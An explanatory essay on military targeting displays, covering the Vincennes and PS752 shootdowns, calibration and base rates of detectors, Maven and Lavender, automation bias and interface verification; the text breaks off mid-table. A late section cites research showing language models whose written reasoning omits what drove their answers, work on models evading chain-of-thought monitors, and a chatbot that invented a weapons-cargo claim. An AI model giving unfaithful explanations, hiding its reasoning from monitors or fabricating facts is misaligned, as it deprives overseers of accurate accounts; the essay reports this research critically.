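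The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers followed events on four large screens, each 42 inches square. These showed a track's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. Someone had to select the track and read its altitude from a small text display on a console, then compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Rogers's own console was set on the gunboats, and he depended on an overloaded voice circuit for the rest. The altitudes he heard were correct until about 10:23:45 local time. He then heard that the aircraft was descending, and turned the firing key at 10:24:05.

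The tactical information coordinator made most of those reports, although his own console showed the correct altitude, which was rising. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the same information on his console but passed the reports on without checking them. The inquiry suggested that stress had led the coordinator to fit the data to an attack he already expected, a process it called "scenario fulfillment". It also said he might have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Three other crew members backed his belief that the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had reached it independently.

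The inquiry explained one crew member's memory of a 7,800-foot altitude more simply, as a memory of the wreckage falling. This fits the tapes, which recorded the aircraft at 8,300 feet 31 seconds after the missiles hit and at 6,500 feet ten seconds later. The explanation cannot account for what people reported before the launch.

The inquiry found no negligence or culpable conduct. It judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that Aegis had "functioned as designed". It also concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe thought this unlikely, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield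 and not answering warnings. He made the same argument about the F-14 label. Without it, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, better altitude and IFF displays might not have saved the airliner, and the blanket label for anything leaving Iran mattered more than either.

Some evidence goes against Crowe's view. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was watching the same aircraft under the same orders. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, writes in his short history *The Fog of War* that the captain of Sides, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing gradually, detected no fighter radar and concluded that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes had a better picture. But Carlson was not in a gun battle, so his judgement doesn't prove that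 Rogers could have reached the same conclusion.

Cox also reports that the first public version of the inquiry left out Vincennes's entry into Iranian waters. The initial official statements had been wrong on other points too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving, at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and outside its usual corridor. His claims all matched what the crew believed but contradicted the ship's own records.

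### The reused track number

Rogers later gave Dotterway another explanation for the reports of a descent in an interview. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474. Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis adopted that number and freed 4474 for reuse. The destroyer Spruance then gave 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship, HMS Manchester, passed that track to Vincennes. As the airliner neared 20 miles, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. By his account, an operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and read out the figures for the A-6, which was descending at high speed.

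The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry's own timeline includes much of this. It records the change of track number from 4474 to 4131 and Manchester's transmission of 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft. It also records that an operator on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds during the minute from 10:22, when that aircraft was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The inquiry concluded that no track crossover had occurred, because Link 11 had never carried two objects numbered 4131. That does not answer Rogers's point about 4474, a number that referred to two different aircraft within a few minutes.

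The best evidence for a mix-up is the speed. In the recorded data, the airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the launch. Two crew members remembered 445 and 450 knots, and the ship's report that evening gave 445. These figures are close to the A-6's 448 knots, and stress alone would not obviously explain them.

The timing fits the numbering explanation less well. The system dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, by roughly 10:23:45 at the latest. The false altitude reports began reaching Rogers at about that moment, so nobody could have read the later ones from 4474. Investigators could not recover the console actions of Rogers and his two closest advisers. Rogers also had an obvious interest in an explanation that blamed the numbering.

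Dotterway found that the correlation between range and altitude strengthened from −0.293 to −0.997 when she removed the 4474 reading. This shows that 4474 was a different aircraft, which was already clear from its position 110 miles away, but it doesn't show what anyone on Vincennes read aloud. Cox treats the mix-up as fact, but the sources he lists are a 2012 history and the inquiry itself.

The 445-knot speed, and perhaps the first suspicion of a dive, probably came from somebody reading the wrong aircraft's figures. That doesn't explain the coordinator's repeated reports in the last 20 seconds, and the inquiry's explanation of those may be right.

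### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) traces the first error to the unit's alignment. After the unit moved to a new position, its crew set its north reference incorrectly. The unit was a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles, according to Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*.

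A radar measures direction relative to its own vehicle, and the software converts this to a compass bearing using the direction in which it believes the vehicle faces. If that setting is wrong by e degrees, every bearing is wrong by the same amount:

displayed bearing = true bearing + e, minus 360 if the total reaches 360 or more

Iran reported an error of 107 degrees. The airliner was at a true bearing of 143 degrees when the operator detected it, so the display showed 143 + 107 = 250 degrees. The aircraft was to the south-east, climbing away from Tehran's international airport, but it appeared to be to the south-west and heading towards the city.

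The error rotated the whole picture around the unit. It left the aircraft's distance, altitude, speed and rate of approach unchanged, so none of those figures would have looked wrong. When the picture is rotated by an angle e, an aircraft at distance R appears 2R sin(e/2) from its true position. For a 107-degree error and an aircraft 10 kilometres away, that is 16 kilometres. To notice the error, the crew would have had to compare the picture with something outside it, such as the airport's known position or another airliner on a published route.

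The same sum offers a rough check on Iran's account. The airliner's true course was 309 degrees, and adding 107 gives 416, or 56 degrees after subtracting 360. The report's text gives the displayed course as 52 degrees, but Binnie noticed that its map shows 56. The match on bearing proves little, because investigators could have obtained 107 by subtracting 143 from 250. The two course figures in the text imply an error of 103 degrees, and Iran's final report in 2021 gave 105, midway between 103 and 107. Software that calculates a course from a few seconds of tracking can easily be wrong by four degrees, so the discrepancy is not strong evidence against Iran's account, but the figures don't independently confirm it either.

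By Iran's own account, the alignment error was only the first of four errors. The military's coordination centre had cleared the flight about 20 minutes earlier, so some people in the air-defence network knew an airliner was leaving. The operator detected the target at 02:43:56 UTC and tried to report it to the centre 25 seconds later, but the message did not get through. He classified the aircraft as a threat and fired at 02:44:41 without the authorisation his orders required. The airliner's transponder was working normally throughout. He fired a second missile 30 seconds after the first.

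Canada, the destination of many of the passengers, appointed its own forensic team. Its 2021 report found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, and judged that the operator had probably decided to fire on his own. It blamed Iran's civil and military authorities for the conditions that allowed this, including leaving the airspace open during a military alert. The team could not determine how the unit fitted into the chain of command. *Operator Action #1*, the part of the report on the misalignment, says Iran had not given enough information to show whether the unit belonged to a larger battery, and had not explained where the coordination centre was or what role it played. These gaps matter because the claim that a message failed depends on who was supposed to receive it. A senior Ukrainian official called the explanation "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its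 story so often, SBS reported in *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane*.

In April 2023 Iran's judiciary announced that a court had convicted ten members of the armed forces. The missile unit's commander received 13 years in prison, and the other nine received between one and three. An association of the victims' families rejected the verdicts. Judging by the sentences, the court put most of the blame on the missile unit, while the Canadian team put much of it higher up. The division of blame depends partly on the alignment claim, which outsiders cannot readily test because Iran holds the unit's recordings and controls access to its crew.

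### Remedies and their costs

The 1988 inquiry recommended that the US Navy look at adding altitude to the large screens and making the IFF listening window follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested displaying "ascending" or "descending". Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Better displays have not ended misidentification. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

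Crowe's suggestion would probably help a hurried captain more than a bare altitude, because with an arrow he would not have to compare two numbers. But the arrow would lag, because software needs more than one measurement to calculate a trend. Flight 655 climbed from 11,400 to 12,950 feet in the last 51 seconds before launch, or about 30 feet per second. If successive readings vary by 100 feet through measurement error, ten seconds of data are enough to reveal that climb. If they vary by 500 feet, the arrow may need half a minute of data, and the display will still show an upward arrow for an aircraft that has just begun to dive. Arrows on 300 tracks would also make the screen harder to read, so a designer could limit them to aircraft that are approaching and nearly within weapon range.

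Showing the age of every track also clutters the display. Two or three extra characters beside each of 300 symbols add up to most of a page of text. Fading a symbol as its last measurement ages takes no extra space, and the exact number of seconds can appear in a panel when the operator selects the track. The same panel can show the source of an identity, but opening it takes a few seconds that the operator may not have. In *Trust in the Machine*, a US Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) imagines a destroyer with less than five seconds between the alarm and the impact of supersonic missiles. Nobody would open a panel in that time, so the most important doubt, such as "identity from one reply", has to be visible on the symbol before the emergency starts.

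The reuse of track numbers is easier to fix. Link 11 numbers use only the digits 0 to 7, so Vincennes's block of 4400 to 4576 held 127 of them. If software kept each released number out of use for an hour, a ship could assign numbers to at most 127 new tracks an hour. The inquiry put commercial traffic over the Gulf at more than 1,000 flights a week, or about six an hour, so one ship would probably have had enough numbers even with boats and false contacts added. Every ship on the link would have to follow the rule, since Spruance, not Vincennes, reused the number. Longer numbers would make reuse unnecessary but would take longer to say over a crowded voice circuit. The software could also answer a request for 4474 with "now 4131", but operators would then have one more message to read.

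An alignment check takes a crew a minute or two after each move, when it may be under pressure to start operating. The crew can point the radar at a landmark whose bearing it knows, or compare the displayed positions of a few airliners with the positions they broadcast. Software could repeat the second comparison continuously and warn the crew if every track were off by the same angle. This requires a receiver, which a unit can use without transmitting, and some civil air traffic, which a unit beside an international airport would usually have had. An enemy could broadcast false positions, so the software should raise an alarm and leave the correction to the crew.

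## Displaying the output of machine-learning models

A single radio reply misled the crew of Vincennes, and a colleague could query the aircraft again and get a different answer. A machine-learning model computes its label from thousands or millions of numbers, and usually no single one explains the result. The operator sees the result as a box around a vehicle, a score such as 92%, or a place near the top of a list.

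### Boxes, scores and ranked lists

A machine-learning model is a formula with a great many adjustable settings, which a computer tunes until the output fits a set of examples. For an object detector, the examples are images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. Given a new image, the detector considers thousands of candidate boxes. For each one it calculates a position, a size and a raw score for every class of object it covers. A common way to turn raw scores into percentages is the softmax formula, where zᵢ is the raw score for class i:

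score for class i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes j)

If the raw scores for "tank", "truck" and "background" are 3, 1 and 0, the box gets 84% for tank, 11% for truck and 4% for background. The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold, and where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score.

The percentages have to add up to 100% across the classes the designers included. Without a class for buses, a school bus still gets a score for "truck", possibly a high one. An object that scores just below the threshold gets no box, so on the screen it looks the same as empty ground.

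A ranked list needs another formula, which usually combines the detector's score with factors the detector did not measure. For example, the software might multiply each score by a value that planners have assigned. A supply truck with a score of 95% and a value of 2 then gets 1.9 points, while a suspected command post with a score of 40% and a value of 9 gets 3.6. The suspected command post ranks first, although it is probably not a command post. An operator who assumes the list is sorted by certainty will wrongly conclude that the command post is the more certain identification.

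None of these numbers is the probability that a target is lawful. Under the laws of armed conflict, an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A score of 92% for "tank" measures only how closely some pixels resemble what the labellers called tanks. The score can be 92% even if the tank is a wreck, its crew is surrendering, or it is parked beside a full hospital.

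### Calibration

A score can also be wrong on its own terms. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the objects it scores at 80% are what it labels them. To measure this, testers sort the scores into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

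Here n_b is the number of objects in bin b and N is the total. The table works through 200 invented detections.

| Scores in the bin | Detections | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of total × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–70% | 40 | 60% | 22 | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 100 | 80% | 65 | 65% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 90–100% | 60 | 95% | 45 | 75% | 20 points | 6.0 |

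The calibration error averages 14.5 percentage points, but it is largest among the highest scores, which an operator is most likely to act on.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) found a calibration error of 16.5 percentage points in one widely used image classifier. Dividing all the raw scores by a single constant before applying the softmax cut the error to about 1.3 points. This correction takes little computation, but it holds only for images like those used to choose the constant. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig et al., 2019) showed that even after this kind of correction, calibration gets worse as images differ more from the training data, for example because of blur or fog.

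A detector can have low calibration error and still not be useful. If 2% of the objects in an area are valid targets, a program that scores every object at 2% is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish targets from other objects.

### Base rates

The share of flagged objects that are valid targets depends heavily on how many valid targets are present. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 objects in an area are valid targets. A detector that finds 90% of the valid targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects will flag 67 objects, of which 18 are valid targets.

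| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid targets | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Everything else | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are valid targets, and flags 90% of the valid targets and 5% of the other objects. It then draws boxes around 18 valid targets and 49 other objects, so only 27% of its boxes are right, although it classifies about 95% of all the objects correctly. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were valid targets, the same detector would flag 180 of them and 40 other objects, and 82% of its boxes would be right. To reach 50% in the original area, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.8%.

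The base rate affects a calibrated score too. If the model responds to each kind of object in the same way in both places, the correction is

odds here = displayed odds × (base-rate odds here / base-rate odds in testing)

If a displayed score of 90% was accurate on test images where half the objects were valid targets, it will be too high in an area where only 20 of 1,000 objects are. The odds in the test were even before scoring, so a score of 90%, or 9 to 1, means the model's output multiplied the odds by 9. In the new area the odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, and the same output raises them to 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%.

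Nobody knows the true base rate on a battlefield, so the software cannot apply this correction directly. It could instead show how many of the last hundred boxes of this kind in this area were confirmed by a later check. Even a rough figure would help an operator more than a second decimal place on the score.

### A locked box after the link is lost

On video, a tracker usually keeps the box on the object. When an operator taps a vehicle on a drone's feed, the tracker stores features of that patch of the image. In each new frame, it searches near the predicted position for the best match and moves the box there. Many trackers also update the stored features so they can follow a vehicle as it turns. "Locked" normally means the match score is above a set threshold.

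The label therefore shows only that the software is following something that resembles what the operator selected, not what the object is or whether the operator was right to select it. The tracker can also switch objects without losing its lock. If a truck passes behind a building and a similar truck comes out, the tracker may follow the second one with an excellent match.

An operator with live video may see the tracker switch to the wrong object and call off the attack. Once the link fails, the box often stays around the vehicle in the last frame, but the drone may since have switched to another vehicle or lost its target. A drone that flies its last 20 seconds without a link, at 30 frames a second, has to match the target from one frame to the next 600 times. If each match had an independent 99.9% chance of staying on the right object, the chance that all 600 would do so is only 55%.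 Real tracking errors come in clusters, so this calculation only illustrates how small risks add up. In the same 20 seconds, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 300 metres, and people can walk into the area around it.

When a drone loses its link, the operator's screen may show an out-of-date image, and how much this matters depends on the target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Just Security reports that the drones could adjust their flight paths, and identify and prioritise targets, after losing the signal. A parked bomber will probably still be there 20 seconds later. A car on a road may have moved, and people may have walked onto the empty pavement beside it. When the link drops, an accurate screen would grey out the box around the target and show the time of the last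 frame, what the drone will now do, and whether an abort command can still reach it.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding targets and managing strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its main contractor. The most detailed public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on official demonstrations, press interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

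The screen shows a map that combines many sources (179 in US Central Command's version in 2024). Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite or drone imagery, and each appears in a yellow box. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, describes blue outlines that mark friendly forces and no-strike areas. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and gets a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares the time to strike, distance and fuel for each option, orders the strike, and watches the result in the same interface. Cameron Stanley, a Pentagon official, said in March 2026 that this work had previously required eight or nine systems.

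The screen also varies with the user's role and security clearance, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews with the Army unit that helped develop the system, the 18th Airborne Corps. This protects secrets, but the person who approves a strike may not see the same evidence on screen as the analyst who proposed it. CSIS's description does not mention whether a yellow box carries a score or whether the user can see how old the underlying record is.

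The published accuracy figures date from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises Bloomberg reporting that analysts in the corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. CSIS believes performance has improved dramatically since then. Neither percentage comes with a false-alarm rate, so nobody can work out from them what share of yellow boxes were right. Soldiers also told Probasco that the algorithms did worse as the weather changed, and that developers were able to improve them quickly.

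The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted 20,000 active users of the Maven Smart System in May 2025 (Breaking Defense, *AI 'unchained'*, 2025). A Pentagon official put the figure above 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). If the two counts are comparable, at least four in five users have less than a year and a half of experience with the system.

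How much happens after a person approves a target depends partly on how the system is configured. According to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Palantir's representatives told the defence publisher Janes that the software can connect "sensor to effector" once an operator has given approval. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. In such an arrangement, nobody looks at the evidence again after approval.

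### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

On 11 March 2026, twelve days into the campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. He said AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name the systems. CSIS and several news outlets identify Maven as one of them and credit it with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number of targets hit reached 13,000 within a month.

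One of the first day's targets was a school in Minab, in southern Iran, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Maven's part in this is known only from officials who took part in an unreleased Pentagon review and spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. US databases still listed the compound as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. Staff fed the record into Maven with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

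Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts may well be true. The software could have ranked the records it received exactly as designed, while users wrongly assumed that it had checked every record on the list. No box was in the wrong place, and no score needed to be miscalibrated for users to make this mistake.

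An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command's civilian-harm team had also shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. These failures would have been dangerous with paper lists too. The software mattered because it helped to cut hours of work on the target list to minutes, which left less time to find the error. A UN fact-finding mission separately concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The US government has not accepted responsibility, though Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

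The military and Palantir have since made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it still cannot correct outdated entries in the official databases. Torpey reports that the new checks have already caught some anomalies, citing one unnamed person familiar with the work. If users over-trusted Maven before it had these checks, they may over-trust it more now. The screen should therefore show which checks the software ran on each target and which it could not run.

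### Lavender

Unlike Maven, whose yellow boxes mostly mark objects, the Israeli military system Lavender reportedly scored people. The main account, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously.

According to the sources, the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned patterns from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for them in everyone else. Examples included frequent changes of phone and membership of a chat group with a known militant. At its peak, the software had marked about 37,000 people. One source recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The sources said little about what the screen looked like.

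The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify each target. The denial seems at odds with an earlier official remark, which Davies and McKernan (2024) reported in the Guardian. At Tel Aviv University in February 2023, an officer from the signals-intelligence Unit 8200 described a tool that starts from known members of a group and finds the rest, though he also said that people made the decisions. The tool may not have been Lavender, but it worked much as the anonymous officers say Lavender does.

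The officers said that a manual check of several hundred people marked by Lavender found that about 90% were marked correctly. Because this is a share of the people marked, it already takes the base rate into account. If the same rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. However, the rate applied only to the threshold in use when the army took the sample, and the sources said that the threshold changed. Lowering it adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate should rise. The check also measured affiliation with a militant group, and one source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, so a model trained on those labels could be counted as correct when it marked someone whom it would be unlawful to attack.

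### How readily people defer to software

Official accounts of both systems present human review of the output as a safeguard. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, can weaken this safeguard.

In the base-rate example, suppose a reviewer approves 95% of the valid targets among the 67 flagged objects and rejects 80% of the others. The reviewer then approves about 17 valid and 10 invalid targets, so 64% of approved strikes are on valid targets. If the reviewer defers to the software and rejects only 50% of the invalid targets, they approve about 24 of them, and the share of approved strikes on valid targets falls to 41%.

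*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that came close to this task. About 550 students and online volunteers identified people in briefly shown images as enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants could change their answers before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they reversed themselves in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their first answers had been right about 70% of the time, so acting on random advice made them substantially less accurate. The participants had no training and nobody's life was at risk, which probably made them more willing to defer to the robot.

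Training does not fully prevent automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six cases and a chatbot's advice to 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

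People also differ in how much they defer to AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to it, those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off with more knowledge. An army that has just increased its users fivefold probably has many people who know only a little about AI.

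Experiments with serving personnel are rarer, and one of the best, from 2005, predates modern machine learning. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St. John and colleagues had 27 experienced US Navy users monitor a crowded simulated airspace while software dimmed the aircraft it rated less threatening. The users responded to threatening aircraft 25% faster with the dimming, which had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be threats. The users also spot-checked the software's ratings. The design probably helped, because a dimmed symbol stays on the screen where an operator can check it, whereas an object below a detector's threshold is not displayed.

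### Whether an explanation reflects the computation

A common proposal is to have the model generate an explanation of its answer, so that the reviewer knows when to disagree. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning it describes what produced the answer.

The usual way to explain an image model's output is a heat map highlighting the pixels that mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained model's settings with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned. Some methods for making heat maps still produced nearly the same map afterwards. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture, so a clear outline of a tank would not have shown why the model labelled it a tank. Other methods passed the test, so a buyer needs to know which method a display uses.

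Targeting software now includes language models, which can produce written explanations of their output. CSIS reports that Maven uses them to answer analysts' questions, find patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may differ.

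Researchers at the same company, Anthropic, have also compared a model's explanation directly with its computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how a model correctly added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

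*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) provides some evidence on the other side, finding that models have trouble hiding their reasoning on tasks too hard to do without writing out the steps. Such reasoning is probably more informative than a justification the model writes after answering. But a targeting display is likely to show a short justification, since operators don't have time to read pages of working.

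Even a faithful explanation may not improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that explanation dashboards add complexity that can compromise human control.

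Linking each claim to evidence that the operator can check without trusting the model is a more reliable use of display space. For the Minab compound, the display could have shown the date of the database entry beside a recent satellite image. Such links would also help operators catch facts that a model has invented. Torpey describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, after which US forces nearly boarded it. Asking for the source document would probably have exposed the error sooner than asking for the chatbot's reasoning.

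### Whether these displays improve targeting

One argument for these systems is that analysts could not keep up with the data without them. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded video that nobody watched. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven in an exercise matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS and CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, both repeated this comparison in 2026, but all three accounts rest on the same finding. The comparison measures speed and staffing, and does not establish that the 20 people chose targets as accurately.

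The best argument for the technology is that time saved on gathering data could go into checking it. Software can compare every target with every available record, including a note that an analyst left in the wrong database in 2019. Experiments give this argument some support. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better on its own. If the software is usually better than its reviewers, they will tend to overrule it when it is right, and if the reviewers are better, it will sometimes mislead them.

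The case against is that commanders may use the saved time for more strikes. Army leaders told Probasco they hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If the 20-person cell divided them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, which makes it hard to judge when to question a system's recommendation. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a Washington hearing in September 2026 complained that targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI has sped up targeting, but argues that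 analysts must still know when to question a recommendation.

Better detection can also lead to a worse strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the passengers were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If Shabibi is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat.

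Shabibi also examines US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Civilian harm went up, and Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the White House had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year, and the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the software. A fair test would compare the share of strikes that hit the wrong people or objects with and without Maven, at a similar pace and under similar rules. The military has the records to attempt this comparison but has not published one.

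## Verifying that the interface matches the control logic

A weapon's control software may have thousands of states, while its screen has a dozen labels, so the designer has to leave out most of the detail. This is safe only if the operator can still predict what the weapon will do. If the software has a finite number of states, a computer can check this exhaustively by comparing a model of the machine with a model of what the operator knows from the screen, the manual and training.

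### Running two models together

Asaf Degani, of NASA's Ames Research Center, and Michael Heymann, of the Technion in Israel, developed a method for making this comparison. Their paper *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* uses four elements. The machine model lists the machine's states and the events that move it between them. The task specification groups those states into specification classes that the user has to be able to tell apart. The interface determines which events the user can see, and the user model describes how the machine behaves, based on all the information available to the user.

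One example is a vehicle transmission with three speeds, which the driver changes with a lever. Within each speed, the transmission shifts automatically between internal torque modes. Low has three modes (L1, L2 and L3), medium has two and high has three. The machine therefore has eight states, but the driver needs to track only three classes: low, medium and high.

Suppose the display shows only the speed. The transmission starts in L1 and shifts itself to L2 and then L3, while the display reads LOW throughout. If the driver pushes the lever up, the transmission goes to medium from L1 or L2 but to high from L3, and the driver cannot tell from the display which to expect.

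To find such cases systematically, the analyst runs the two models side by side and records every pair of states they can reach together. An event that the display reports individually moves both models. If the display reports only that one of a group of events has happened, the user model moves without distinguishing between them. An event that the display does not report at all moves the machine alone. The analyst then looks for three kinds of pair:

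- An error state is a pair in which the user model does not indicate the specification class the machine is actually in.
- A blocking state is a pair in which the machine can make a change that the display reports but the user model leaves out.
- An augmenting state is a pair in which the user model offers a mode change that the machine will not make.

*On abstractions and simplifications* defines an interface and user model as correct if there are no error states and no blocking states. In the transmission example, a driver who expects medium when the machine has shifted to high is in an error state. A third category, augmenting states, comes from related work by the same two researchers.

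Heymann and Degani also draw an interface that divides LOW into LOW-1, from which an up-shift leads to medium, and LOW-2, from which it leads to high. The driver needs a way to tell the two apart. A light that comes on only in L3 would be enough. Signaling each up-shift would leave the two indistinguishable, because the shifts from L1 to L2 and from L2 to L3 would produce the same signal.

### A launcher with a hidden mode

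The same method can be applied to a fictional missile launcher. The launcher is in manual or automatic mode and on standby or ready, and a hostile track is present or absent. In manual mode, it fires only if the crew presses "fire" while it is ready and a track is present. In automatic mode, it fires as soon as it is ready and a track is present. A supervisor at another post selects the mode, and the crew's screen does not show which mode is selected.

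| State | Mode | Status | Hostile track | Crew's screen | Effect of "set ready" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Manual | Standby | Absent | STANDBY, no track | Goes to state 3 and waits |
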